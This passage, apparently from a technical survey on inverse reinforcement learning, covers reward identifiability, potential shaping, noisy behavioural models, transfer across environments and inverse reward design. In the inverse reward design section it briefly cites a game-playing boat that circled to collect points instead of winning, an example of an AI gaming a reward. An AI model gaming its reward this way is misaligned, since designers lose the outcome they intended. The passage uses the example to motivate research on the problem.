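Ng and Russell assumed that the reward depends only on the state and selected the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the person's behaviour is not evidence that the margin is wide.

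### Potential shaping

Some of this ambiguity has a simple structure, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and change the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential shaping*. The new reward function adds the potential of each state on entry, discounted by one step, and takes it back on departure. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms are

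γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Every term cancels except −Φ(s₀). The person cannot change the starting state, so shaping changes the total of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking the same.

In the version of the example where staying has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, suppose A has a potential of 0 and B has a potential of 10.

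| | Staying in A | Going from A to B | Each step in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Shaped reward | 1 | 9 | −1 |

Staying forever is worth 10, as before. Going now gives a reward of 9 immediately, then −1 at every later step. Those later steps are worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so going is still worth 0.

If A is a job and B is retirement, the original reward function describes someone who enjoys the work and is indifferent to retirement. The shaped one describes someone who would be overjoyed to leave but then unhappy every day. But both people keep working, and the job is worth 10 more than retirement to each of them.

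### Noisy behaviour

Optimal behaviour reveals which action is best but not by how much. If people take worse actions less often the more they lose by them, their mistakes contain additional information. A common model of such behaviour is *maximum causal entropy*, also called entropy-regularised behaviour. In this model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(s, a) + λH(π(·|s)) ) ], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

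H is the *entropy* of the person's choice in state s. It is zero if the person always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. The weight λ determines how noisy the behaviour is. Skalse and Abate motivate the bonus with the example of a traveller who chooses between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes might sensibly take the direct train, because the faster route works only if nothing goes wrong.

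The model leads to an equation for the reward function in three steps.

1. Let V(s) be the highest total, including bonuses, that the person can expect from state s onwards. The value of taking action a in s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

   Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

2. In state s, the person chooses the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise the average of Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s). At the maximum, this quantity is equal for all actions, since otherwise the person could gain by shifting some probability from one action to another. Its average is V(s), so for every action

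   V(s) = Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s).

Since the probabilities sum to one, V(s) = λ log Σ e^(Q(s, a)/λ). Substituting this into the equation of step 1 gives the *soft Bellman equation*. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/λ), which for two actions is the logistic rule.

3. Substituting step 1 into step 2 and rearranging gives

   R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Could the behaviour reveal V as well? Cao and colleagues prove that it cannot. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and use v in place of V to define a reward function. Under this reward function, Q(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) solves the soft Bellman equation, because

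λ log Σ e^(Q(s, a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s).

The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so a person with this reward function would follow exactly the observed policy. Every choice of v therefore gives a reward function that fits the observed policy perfectly.

No other reward functions fit. If R₁ and R₂ lead to the same policy, with values V₁ and V₂, then subtracting one equation from the other cancels the term λ log π(a|s). What remains is

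R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a) = V₁(s) − V₂(s) − γE[V₁(s′) − V₂(s′)],

which is potential shaping with Φ = V₂ − V₁. In a fixed environment, then, noisy behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and no further. According to Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had already proved this in 2002 for an equivalent model.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

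### Now or later

Suppose that many recordings of the person in A show "stay" 80 percent of the time and "go" 20 percent of the time, and that λ is 1. If v is zero in both states, the rewards are the logarithms of the probabilities: −0.22 for staying, −1.61 for going and 0 for each step in B. If v is 10 in A and 0 in B, the rewards are 0.78, 8.39 and 0, respectively. Staying has the higher immediate reward in the first set and going has a much higher one in the second, but both sets predict the same 80 and 20 percent split.

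What the frequencies do reveal is the difference in total value between two actions in the same state:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ).

Here the difference is log 4, or about 1.39, in favour of staying. It combines the immediate reward with everything that follows, including the entropy bonuses, and we cannot tell from the behaviour how much each contributes.

If the person did not care about the future, γ would be zero, and differences in total value would be differences in immediate reward. The only ambiguity left would be a constant for each state, added to all its rewards, just as adding 5 to every utility changes nothing under the logistic rule. With a positive γ, raising every reward in B by the same amount still has no effect on choices made in B, but it makes B a better destination. The reward for going there then has to fall to fit the same behaviour.

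*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that setting v to zero everywhere gives a valid reward function in any environment. An analyst can therefore construct a reward function by recording how often the person takes each action and taking the logarithms of those frequencies. This function fits the behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond the recorded frequencies. Cao and colleagues note that many algorithms implicitly do something similar, because they treat the person as someone who considers only the next reward.

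### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate work out the ambiguity for the three standard models of behaviour (optimal, maximum-causal-entropy and Boltzmann-rational). The Boltzmann-rational model is the first section's logistic rule for policies, with reliability β. Unlike the maximum-causal-entropy model, it includes no entropy bonuses in Q.

| Behavioural model | What the policy reveals | What remains open |
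|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The best actions in each state | Potential shaping, and any other change that keeps the same actions best |
| Boltzmann-rational | Differences in total value between actions | Potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward is spread over its outcomes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Differences in total value between actions, including future bonuses | The same as for Boltzmann-rational behaviour |

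The point about outcomes arises because Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well as the action. For example, a commuter's bus is late one day in five. Raising the reward for a late bus by 4 and lowering the reward for a punctual one by 1 leaves the expected reward of waiting unchanged, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The commuter decides whether to wait before knowing if the bus is late, so the behaviour stays the same. Changing the reward for outcomes that never occur doesn't affect behaviour either.

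Optimal behaviour leaves much more of the reward function undetermined. One can choose any value for each state and give the best actions exactly the rewards that produce it. Every other action can then have any reward too low to reach that value. If a commuter always cycles, the observer learns that cycling is best but not whether the bus or the car comes second. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except one with a single state and two actions, some pair of reward functions has the same best policies but ranks the other policies differently. Ties can make the data even less informative. Someone who likes two routes equally but always takes the left one behaves just like someone who dislikes the right one.

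Optimal behaviour also does not reveal the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward changes no decision. Under the Boltzmann model with a known β, doubling every reward would change the odds of choosing one option over another from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, so the odds reveal the scale. But if β is unknown, the observer cannot distinguish someone with strong preferences from someone with weaker preferences who chooses more reliably.

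Although the two noisy models leave the same kinds of change open, they do not lead to the same reward functions. For a person who stays 80 percent of the time, with β and λ both equal to 1, the Boltzmann model gives

10x − y − 9z = 1.39,

while maximum causal entropy gives

10x − y − 9z = −0.62.

No reward function satisfies both equations. Under the first, staying in A forever earns more reward than going to B, as the person's choices suggest, but under the second it earns less. The difference comes from the entropy bonus. A person who stays in A will face the same choice again and can collect another bonus, but there is nothing to choose in B. So under maximum causal entropy, a person might stay most of the time even though leaving would earn more reward.

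In either noisy model, the remaining ambiguity does not affect comparisons between policies in the same environment. Under every reward function that fits the maximum-causal-entropy model, going is worth 0.62 more than staying forever. More generally, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that every reward function that fits gives the same difference in value between any two policies. This depends on keeping the same transitions and discount factor, and the next section considers what happens when they change.

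### Choosing one reward function

Economists call the same problem *dynamic discrete choice*. A standard example is John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine. In these models, people always take the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random part that only they can see. If these hidden payoffs follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as under maximum causal entropy. Kang proves that with λ = 1 and hidden payoffs of matching scale and zero mean, the two models give every sequence of states and actions the same probability. An observer therefore cannot tell from the data whether someone likes to be unpredictable or responds to circumstances that nobody else can see.

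To get a single reward function, economists usually add a *normalisation*, a condition that exactly one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour satisfies. A common choice is to fix in advance the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*, often at zero. Magnac and Thesmar showed that fixing these rewards determines all the others.

In the example, let the analyst set the reward for going and the reward for each step in B to zero. The value of B is then 0, and so is the total value of going. Step 2 above gives

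V(A) = 0 − log 0.2 = 1.61, and Q(A, stay) = 1.61 + log 0.8 = 1.39.

Subtracting the discounted value of being in A again gives the reward for staying, 1.39 − 0.9 × 1.61 = −0.06. Other conditions lead to other rewards:

| Condition | Staying in A | Going from A to B | Each step in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| v is zero in both states | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Going and steps in B pay 0 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying and steps in B pay 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
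| Going pays 0 and steps in B pay 1.18 | 1 | 0 | 1.18 |

Apart from rounding, the rewards in each row imply that the person will stay 80 percent of the time. Whether staying is unpleasant, neutral or pleasant depends on the row, and hence on the analyst's condition. If the last row describes the person's real rewards, an analyst who uses the condition in the second row is right about going but wrong about B. Because of that mistake, the analyst estimates the reward for staying as −0.06 when it is really 1.

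Normalisation is therefore a convention. Kang stresses that it does not restrict which behaviour the model can represent, and for the same reason no behaviour can show that an anchor is wrong. The procedure in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* illustrates this. It first estimates the policy, whose logarithm is already a reward function that fits the behaviour. It then solves a linear equation for the one amount of shaping that satisfies the analyst's condition. This second stage requires information about how actions lead from state to state, but no further information about the person's preferences.

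An anchor can be more than a convention if independent evidence supports it. The cost of a new engine, for instance, appears on an invoice. The paper suggests using records of patients' outcomes to fix the average reward of standard medical care in each state. Such evidence reduces the ambiguity, but it comes from outside the observed choices.

Treating a state as terminal also constrains its potential, which Skalse and colleagues require to be zero because, by definition, no reward comes after the process ends. If B is terminal, z is 0 by assumption, and only one of the example's two unknowns is left.

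Another approach is to restrict the form of the reward function. If the reward depends only on the current state, staying and going must give the same reward, because the person does both in A. With x = y, the equation 10x − y − 9z = −0.62 becomes x − z = −0.07, so the reward for each step in A is 0.07 less than for a step in B. Only a constant added to both rewards is still unknown.

Unlike an anchor, this is a substantive claim about the person. It rules out, for example, the possibility that leaving takes effort. It also does not always help. If every action in a state led to the same place, we could not learn from the person's choices there which places are better. Kang examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method that tries to learn the reward and the shaping separately, and shows that it succeeds only under four conditions: the reward depends only on the state,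 each action's outcome is certain, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum.

### Learning from a finite number of recordings

A real observer has to estimate the policy from limited data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies how quickly the estimate improves with more data when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features whose weights are limited in size. The observer has n independent recordings of a person who follows the maximum-causal-entropy model for a fixed number of steps.

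They measure errors in predicted behaviour by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a recording and the probability that the fitted model gives it. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Once n is large enough, this error is with high probability at most of order 1/n, so ten times as many recordings reduce the bound about tenfold. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning typically fell only in proportion to 1/√n, so a tenfold reduction took a hundred times as many recordings.

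The guarantee for the weights has the same rate, but it depends on a particular way of measuring their error. If θ is the true list of weights and θ̂ the estimate, the squared error is

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ).

H here is a matrix, not the entropy, and it describes how strongly the predicted behaviour responds to changes in the weights. The more an error in the weights would change the predictions, the larger its size under H, and an error that would not change them has size zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two lists of weights lead to the same distribution of recordings exactly when their difference has size zero under H. Their main theorem assumes that there are no directions in which a change to the weights has size zero, but they state that the analysis extends to cases with such directions once these are factored out.

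The traveller from the first section, for whom quiet and space always went together, is a case with one step per recording. With true weights of (2, 1), the formula for the squared error becomes

0.045 × (error in w₁ + error in w₂)².

The factor 0.045 is 0.953 × 0.047, the product of the probabilities of the two choices. An estimate of (1, 2) is off by −1 in one weight and +1 in the other, so its measured error is zero. By standard large-sample theory, the typical error in w₁ + w₂ is about 0.15 after 1,000 choices and 0.015 after 100,000. The error in the predicted choices falls from about 0.0005 to 0.000005 over the same range. The traveller's behaviour is therefore learnable at a known rate, although the weights are not identified.

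A more efficient method would make little difference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, in environments without chance, no estimator can make the squared error of the weights shrink faster than 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even if the observer already knows the weights to within an arbitrarily small region. When actions have uncertain outcomes, their upper and lower bounds can differ, and the paper leaves open whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible accuracy.

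The rate can also make weights that are identified but hardly affect behaviour seem easier to estimate than they are. For the traveller who cares only about quiet, with a weight of 20, the factor in front of the squared error is about two billionths. The measured error still falls as 1/n, but reducing the typical error in the weight itself to 0.1 would take nearly 50 billion choices.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, obtain convergence rates for a complete reward function by adding a convention for choosing among the reward functions that fit the policy. They select the one whose square has the smallest average over the states and actions that the person visits in the long run. If a model with a fixed number of parameters can represent the policy, the squared error in estimating this reward function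 falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of observed steps.

If the observer assumes only that the values of actions vary smoothly with the state, learning is slower. With d continuous state variables and smoothness s, the squared error falls roughly as N^(−2s/(2s + d)). For s = 1, halving the squared error takes four times as much data with two state variables and 32 times as much with eight. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no estimator can achieve a better rate in general, even if the observer already knows how much shaping the reward function contains. The slow rate is therefore purely a learning problem, separate from identification.

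The estimates converge to the selected reward function, which may not be the person's own. Adding a constant to every reward is a form of shaping, so the reward function with the smallest average squared reward always has an average reward of zero over the person's behaviour. This average is therefore the same for two people who act alike, even if one enjoys every day and the other suffers through each one.

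## Does the remaining ambiguity matter, and can new environments remove it?

This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer, according to Skalse and colleagues' test from the first section. Copying a person in the same environment always passes this test, because all of these reward functions predict the same behaviour.

The remaining ambiguity also doesn't matter for finding the best policy in that environment if the person follows one of the noisy models, because all the reward functions that fit their behaviour rank policies in the same way. Skalse and Abate show that for a person who always acts optimally, the ambiguity is harmless only if their behaviour reveals every action tied for best. If the person may be breaking ties arbitrarily, a reward of zero for everything also fits, and a robot optimising that reward could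 do anything.

Data from noisy behaviour are also enough to rank all policies, but data from optimal behaviour are not. For instance, if the commuter who always cycles has a flat tyre, an assistant cannot tell from past behaviour whether to suggest the bus or the car.

### When the environment changes

People often need reward functions for unprecedented situations. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been very high and has varied little, so past behaviour hardly shows what drivers would do if the tax fell. Economists therefore estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict the effects of other rates. Such predictions are reliable only if reward functions that imply the same behaviour in the old environment also imply the same behaviour in the new one.

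Rewards that fit the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another. In the previous section's example, a person always stays in state A, a job, and never goes to state B, retirement. With a discount factor of 0.9, this behaviour fits both the original rewards of 1 for staying, 0 for going and 0 for each step in B, and the shaped rewards of 1, 9 and −1. If the company immediately rehires everyone who leaves, "go" leads back to A. Staying forever is still worth 10 under both sets of rewards, but going every time is worth 0 under the original rewards and 9 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 9 + … = 90 under the shaped ones. A robot with the shaped rewards would therefore resign at every step and earn nothing by the original rewards.

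In the old environment, the negative rewards for steps in B cancelled out the reward of 9 for going there, but in the new one the robot collects the 9 without ever reaching B.

The shaping bonus for an action depends on where the action leads. With the potentials from the earlier example, going from A back to A should earn a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, not 9. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping never changes the ranking of policies in any environment if the reward function gives each transition its own reward and the shaping follows the transitions. But in the observed behaviour, going never led from A back to A, so the behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for that transition. A learner who gives each transition its own reward will have to guess this one, while a learner who gives each action a single reward will carry the 9 over.

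Noisy behaviour has the same problem. The previous section gave four sets of rewards that all predict a person will stay 80 percent of the time. The table shows how often the person would stay after each of two changes.

| Rewards for staying, going and each step in B | Original environment | "Go" leads back to A | Discount factor falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.22, −1.61, 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
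| −0.06, 0, 0 | 80% | 48% | 60% |
| 0, 0.62, 0 | 80% | 35% | 51% |
| 1, 0, 1.18 | 80% | 73% | 75% |

Even a tiny change in the environment can make the remaining ambiguity matter. The commuter's bus is late one day in five, so adding 400 to the reward for a late bus and subtracting 100 from the reward for a punctual one leaves the expected reward of waiting unchanged. If the bus is late 21 percent of the time instead, the same adjustments raise the expected reward of waiting by 0.21 × 400 − 0.79 × 100 = 5. A learner who had settled on the adjusted rewards would then overvalue waiting by 5, and might recommend it to a commuter who would do better to walk. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour disagree about the best policy. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, provided that actions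 affect what happens next.

These are worst cases, and small changes do damage only if the rewards are extreme. If all rewards lie between −10 and 10, one more late bus in a hundred changes the expected reward of waiting by at most 0.2. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) assumes bounded rewards and gives a condition under which a reward function learned from one person transfers to slightly different environments.

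### Two discount factors or two environments

The last column of the table suggests a remedy. An observer who also saw how often the person stays with a discount factor of 0.5 could rule out at least three of the four rows. To see how much this reveals in general, let x be the reward for staying, y the reward for going and z the reward for each step in B. If the person stays with probability p, the maximum-causal-entropy model with λ = 1 implies

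x − (1 − γ)y − γz = log p − (1 − γ) log(1 − p).

With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, this is the previous section's equation divided by ten. With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.75, it becomes x − 0.5y − 0.5z = 0.41. Rewards of about 1, 0 and 1.18 satisfy both equations, and the only other solutions add the same constant to all three. The observer can now predict that the person would stay 73 percent of the time if "go" led back to A. The observer still can't tell whether the person enjoys life in either state, because the constant could be −100.

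Cao and colleagues generalise this to any two people who have the same reward function but different discount factors or different transition probabilities. Their policies identify the reward function up to a constant if the two environments are *value-distinguishing*. This means that if two functions w and w̃ of the state satisfy

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, then at least one of them is constant. Here γ and E belong to one environment, and γ̃ and Ẽ to the other. In other words, no shaping except a constant goes unnoticed in both environments.

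Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Each action has a transition matrix in each environment, T₁ and T₂. For each action, the test places I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where I is the identity matrix and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, then stacks the results for all actions. With n states, the rewards are identified up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. If only the discount factor differs between environments, the actions must differ enough in where they lead that the differences between one action's transition matrix and those of the others, stacked in the same way, have rank n − 1.

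With finite data, the rank condition may hold and still be of little use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a person who receives a reward of 1 for each step in a good state and 0 for each step in a bad one. In one environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the person does. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that one action, taken in the bad state, raises it slightly, say to 0.26. The rank condition holds, but the person has almost no influence on events and so chooses almost at random. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the person takes the harmful action 49.8 percent of the time, and someone with exactly opposite values takes it 50.2 percent of the time. Telling them apart with 95 percent reliability takes more than 130,000 choices in the bad state. Yet in a third environment, where people in the good state can choose whether to remain there, the first person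 would remain 66 percent of the time and the second only 36 percent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank condition with a measure of how much two environments differ. They prove that if the difference is large enough, a reward function that nearly fits the behaviour in both will transfer to any transition probabilities.

All these results assume that the observer knows both discount factors and that the two people share a reward function. In the example with A and B, the observer could never detect a mistake in these assumptions from the data, because any two frequencies of staying are consistent with some shared reward function.

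An observer who watches one person approach a deadline doesn't need a second person. Suppose nothing matters after the last step. On that step the person has no future to consider, so the observer can infer the difference between x and y from how often the person stays or goes. One step earlier, the person also considers what comes next, and the observer can use the frequencies at that step to infer how z compares with x and y. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the rewards stay the same over time, the observer knows the reward at the end, every state is reachable, and different sequences of actions divide the time between states in sufficiently different ways.

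### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can design the environments does not have to wait for a suitable pair. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider, for example, a psychologist who watches a mouse in a series of mazes. They show that if the reward depends only on the state and the mouse behaves optimally, well-chosen environments can eliminate all ambiguity except the reward's scale and an added constant, unless the mouse is completely indifferent. The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required. If the experimenter can only choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to the best possible strategy.

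Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a known reward for each task to the person's own unknown rewards. For instance, a driver might be rewarded for parking but also care about not boxing in the neighbours. To learn the unknown rewards, the researchers use an environment where the person can either stay in a state or move permanently to a reference state with a reward of zero. If the experimenter offers a bonus b for staying, an optimal person stays only if their own reward for the state is at least −b. Each demonstration can therefore halve the range of possible rewards, as in the earlier search for a discount factor, but for every state at once. Because the sizes of the bonuses are known, they also determine the scale of the person's rewards.

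This requires the experimenter to control both the payoffs and the consequences of actions, and the person to respond optimally and show what they would do from every starting state. That might be feasible in a computer game, but hardly for decisions about careers or medical treatment.

Amin and colleagues also study a setting in which the agent has no control over the tasks. For each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, the person objects and demonstrates the best policy. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a region of possible values for the d unknown rewards, and acts as if the centre were correct. Each demonstration after a mistake rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of the centre, and the agent draws a new ellipsoid around the remaining half. With ten unknown rewards, this shrinks the volume by at least 4 percent each time.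 The total number of mistakes is at most of order

d² log(d/ε),

however many tasks there are and whatever their order.

The agent may never identify the reward function. If the same task comes up every day, it can copy the first demonstration without learning anything about rewards that affect only other tasks. The bound also doesn't restrict when the mistakes occur, so an agent that has done well for years can still fail at an unfamiliar task. The person must therefore remain available to judge the agent's proposals. A person who can recognise a bad policy only by its results can't correct it until the agent has carried it out.

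### Transfer without identification

Some ambiguity would remain after all these observations, but it is harmless for some purposes. Suppose a commuter's rewards depend partly on the weather. Adding 5 to every reward on sunny days raises every policy's total reward by the same amount, because the commuter can't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the environment contains a variable like this, the reward function is never identified, even up to a constant, however many people one observes. This doesn't matter for predicting the commute in a rainier year, but it would matter for deciding whether the commuter should move to a sunnier country.

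Rolland and colleagues also show that behaviour in two environments is enough to find the best policy in a third if and only if observing someone in the third would not narrow down the reward function any further. They tested this in a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent. After observing four agents under different wind patterns, they could find the best policy for any other pattern, although they still could not identify the reward function.

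In a model of a firm's investments, productivity varies for reasons beyond the firm's control. Data from two firms with different productivity volatility gave a rank of 552, well short of the 799 needed to identify the rewards, but were enough to predict behaviour under much higher volatility. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the data identified the weights exactly.

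Better estimation does not help when the condition for transfer fails. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) first choose a single reward function through a normalisation, such as fixing the reward for giving a patient no treatment. They then study how best to use it in a new environment when data are limited. They estimate the reward function and find a policy together, in what they call a coupled minimax approach, instead of using the obvious method of estimating the reward function first and then treating it as correct. This largely prevents errors in fitting the old environment from carrying over to the new one.

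In a simulation of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment options, the coupled approach reduced the mean squared error in the estimated values of actions from 5.4 to 3.2 when there were few demonstrations. The resulting policies improved much less, with their average shortfall from the best policy falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

With unlimited data, both methods converge to the same answer, which depends on the normalisation. The normalisation was only a convention in the old environment, but it can become a substantive assumption in a new one where actions have different consequences. If the last row of the earlier table describes the person's real rewards, the person will stay 73 percent of the time when "go" leads back to A. An analyst who sets the rewards for going and for B to zero will predict 48 percent, and more data from the old environment would not correct the mistake.

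### What routes reveal about drivers

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), mentioned in the previous section, shows how useful a reward function can be without being fully identified. Most of its model's parameters are separate adjustments for individual stretches of road. The model's best route exactly matched the driver's for 49.6 percent of car trips in the test data. The match rate was 42.8 percent for a baseline that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties, such as one for unpaved roads, and 38.9 percent for choosing the fastest route.

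The model also transfers in a limited sense. Each destination creates a slightly different environment, and the same rewards for roads work for all of them, which is much more practical than learning a separate policy for every destination. But the road network stays the same, and a model trained in one region predicts less well in others. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to local preferences, though differences in the roads or map data could have a similar effect.

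Accurate predictions do not show that the behavioural model is right. In tests on nine cities, the researchers combined the same type of reward function with different assumptions about how drivers choose. A version of the Boltzmann model matched 49.9 percent of car trips, maximum entropy 50.1 percent, and a mixture of the two 50.3 percent. These assumptions predict routes almost equally well, but they can lead to different conclusions about rewards, as the previous section explained.

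A learned reward can correct an error in the map rather than reflect a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a stretch of road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward that offset the mistaken penalty. This correction is right for recommending routes, but it doesn't mean that drivers prefer gated roads. If someone locked the gate, the reward would be misleading. The trips also come from people who were using the app's navigation, so some drivers may have just followed its directions.

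Even perfect data on drivers' routes would not determine all of their values. Suppose we add 5 to the reward for every road into a town and subtract 5 for every road out of it. The total reward stays the same for a route through the town, rises by 5 for a route that ends there, and falls by 5 for a route that starts there. Routes with the same start and destination all change by the same amount, so no number of recorded routes could reveal whether drivers like being in the town. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a navigation app, which takes the destination as given. But a planner who wants to know whether people would visit the town more often if the journey were shorter needs data on which trips people choose to make.

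## What can be inferred from a reward function that a designer wrote?

Instead of inferring a reward function from behaviour, we could ask a robot's designer to write one. But designers usually work by trial and error, adjusting the reward function until the robot behaves well in the situations they have thought of. Many reward functions would pass this test, so the one they write, called the *proxy reward*, may differ from the one they intend. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a racing boat in a video game that circled in place to collect points instead of trying to win.

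Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example is a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward function that favours short paths and penalises grass. The robot then comes across lava, for which the designer never chose a value, and may drive straight in if it takes the reward function literally. They propose that the robot should treat the written reward function as evidence about the intended one, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. They call this inference *inverse reward design*.

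### The written reward as evidence

The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour they would like in the training environment. Let ξ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions the robot goes through, and let φ(ξ) list its features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells. The reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(ξ). The designer has the weights w in mind but writes the weights w̃. In the training environment M̃, a robot with the written weights produces trajectories whose average features are φ̃. The probability of writing w̃ is then

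P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w).

This is the logistic choice rule again, except that the options are now reward functions. The number β measures how reliably the designer picks a good one. Z̃(w) is the *normalising constant*, which makes the probabilities of all the reward functions the designer could have written add up to one:

Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃(w′)) dw′,

where φ̃(w′) stands for the average features that would have resulted from writing w′. If P(w) is the robot's prior belief about the intended weights, Bayes' rule gives the posterior belief

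P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

For example, suppose the training map has two routes to the target. One takes 4 steps, 3 of them over grass, and the other takes 6 steps over dirt. Each step has a penalty of 1, and β is 1. The designer can choose between two reward functions, one for each route, and writes the one that leads the robot over dirt. If the designer thinks each grass cell has an extra penalty of 2, the grass route is worth −4 − 6 = −10 and the dirt route −6, so the probability of this choice is 1/(1 + e^(−4)) = 0.982. If the extra penalty is only 0.5, the grass route is worth −5.5, and the probability is 0.378. A robot that initially considered both penalties equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 0.72.

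All of this information comes from the normalising constant. The dirt route contains no grass, so exp(β w·φ̃) is e^(−6) whatever the weight on grass. We can learn about grass only by comparing the dirt route with the route the designer rejected.

In realistic problems, the normalising constant is hard to compute because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward function the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first sums over a random sample of reward functions. The second replaces the integral with one over all possible trajectories, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In effect, the robot works out what it would do in the training environment with the written reward function, then treats this behaviour as β demonstrations by the designer.

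### Why the weight on lava remains unknown

Now add a weight ℓ for each lava cell, and let u stand for all the other weights. The training map has no lava, so every reward function the designer could write leads to trajectories with zero lava cells. If ψ̃ lists the average of the other features, then

w·φ̃ = u·ψ̃ + ℓ × 0 = u·ψ̃.

The same cancellation occurs for every alternative in the normalising constant, which therefore depends only on u. The whole likelihood is a function of u alone, which we can call L(u). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior is

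P(u, ℓ | w̃, M̃) = [ P(u)L(u) / c ] × P(ℓ), where c = ∫ P(u)L(u) du.

Integrating over u leaves P(ℓ). The robot's belief about lava after reading the reward function is exactly its belief before.

More reward functions for the same map would not identify ℓ, the intended weight on lava. With n of them, L(u) becomes the product L₁(u) × L₂(u) × … × Lₙ(u), which still does not contain ℓ. Intended reward functions that differ only in ℓ therefore remain observationally equivalent.

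If the prior does link the weights, for example because the robot believes that people who dislike grass also tend to dislike lava, learning about grass will change its belief about lava. But the link comes from the prior, and no reward function written for this map could confirm or refute it.

It follows from the derivation that even if a designer thinks of lava and writes in a penalty of 100, the robot learns nothing from the penalty when the training map, M̃, contains no lava. The robot behaves the same way in M̃ with or without the penalty, so the model gives both written reward functions the same likelihood. To convey the penalty, the designer has to include lava in M̃.

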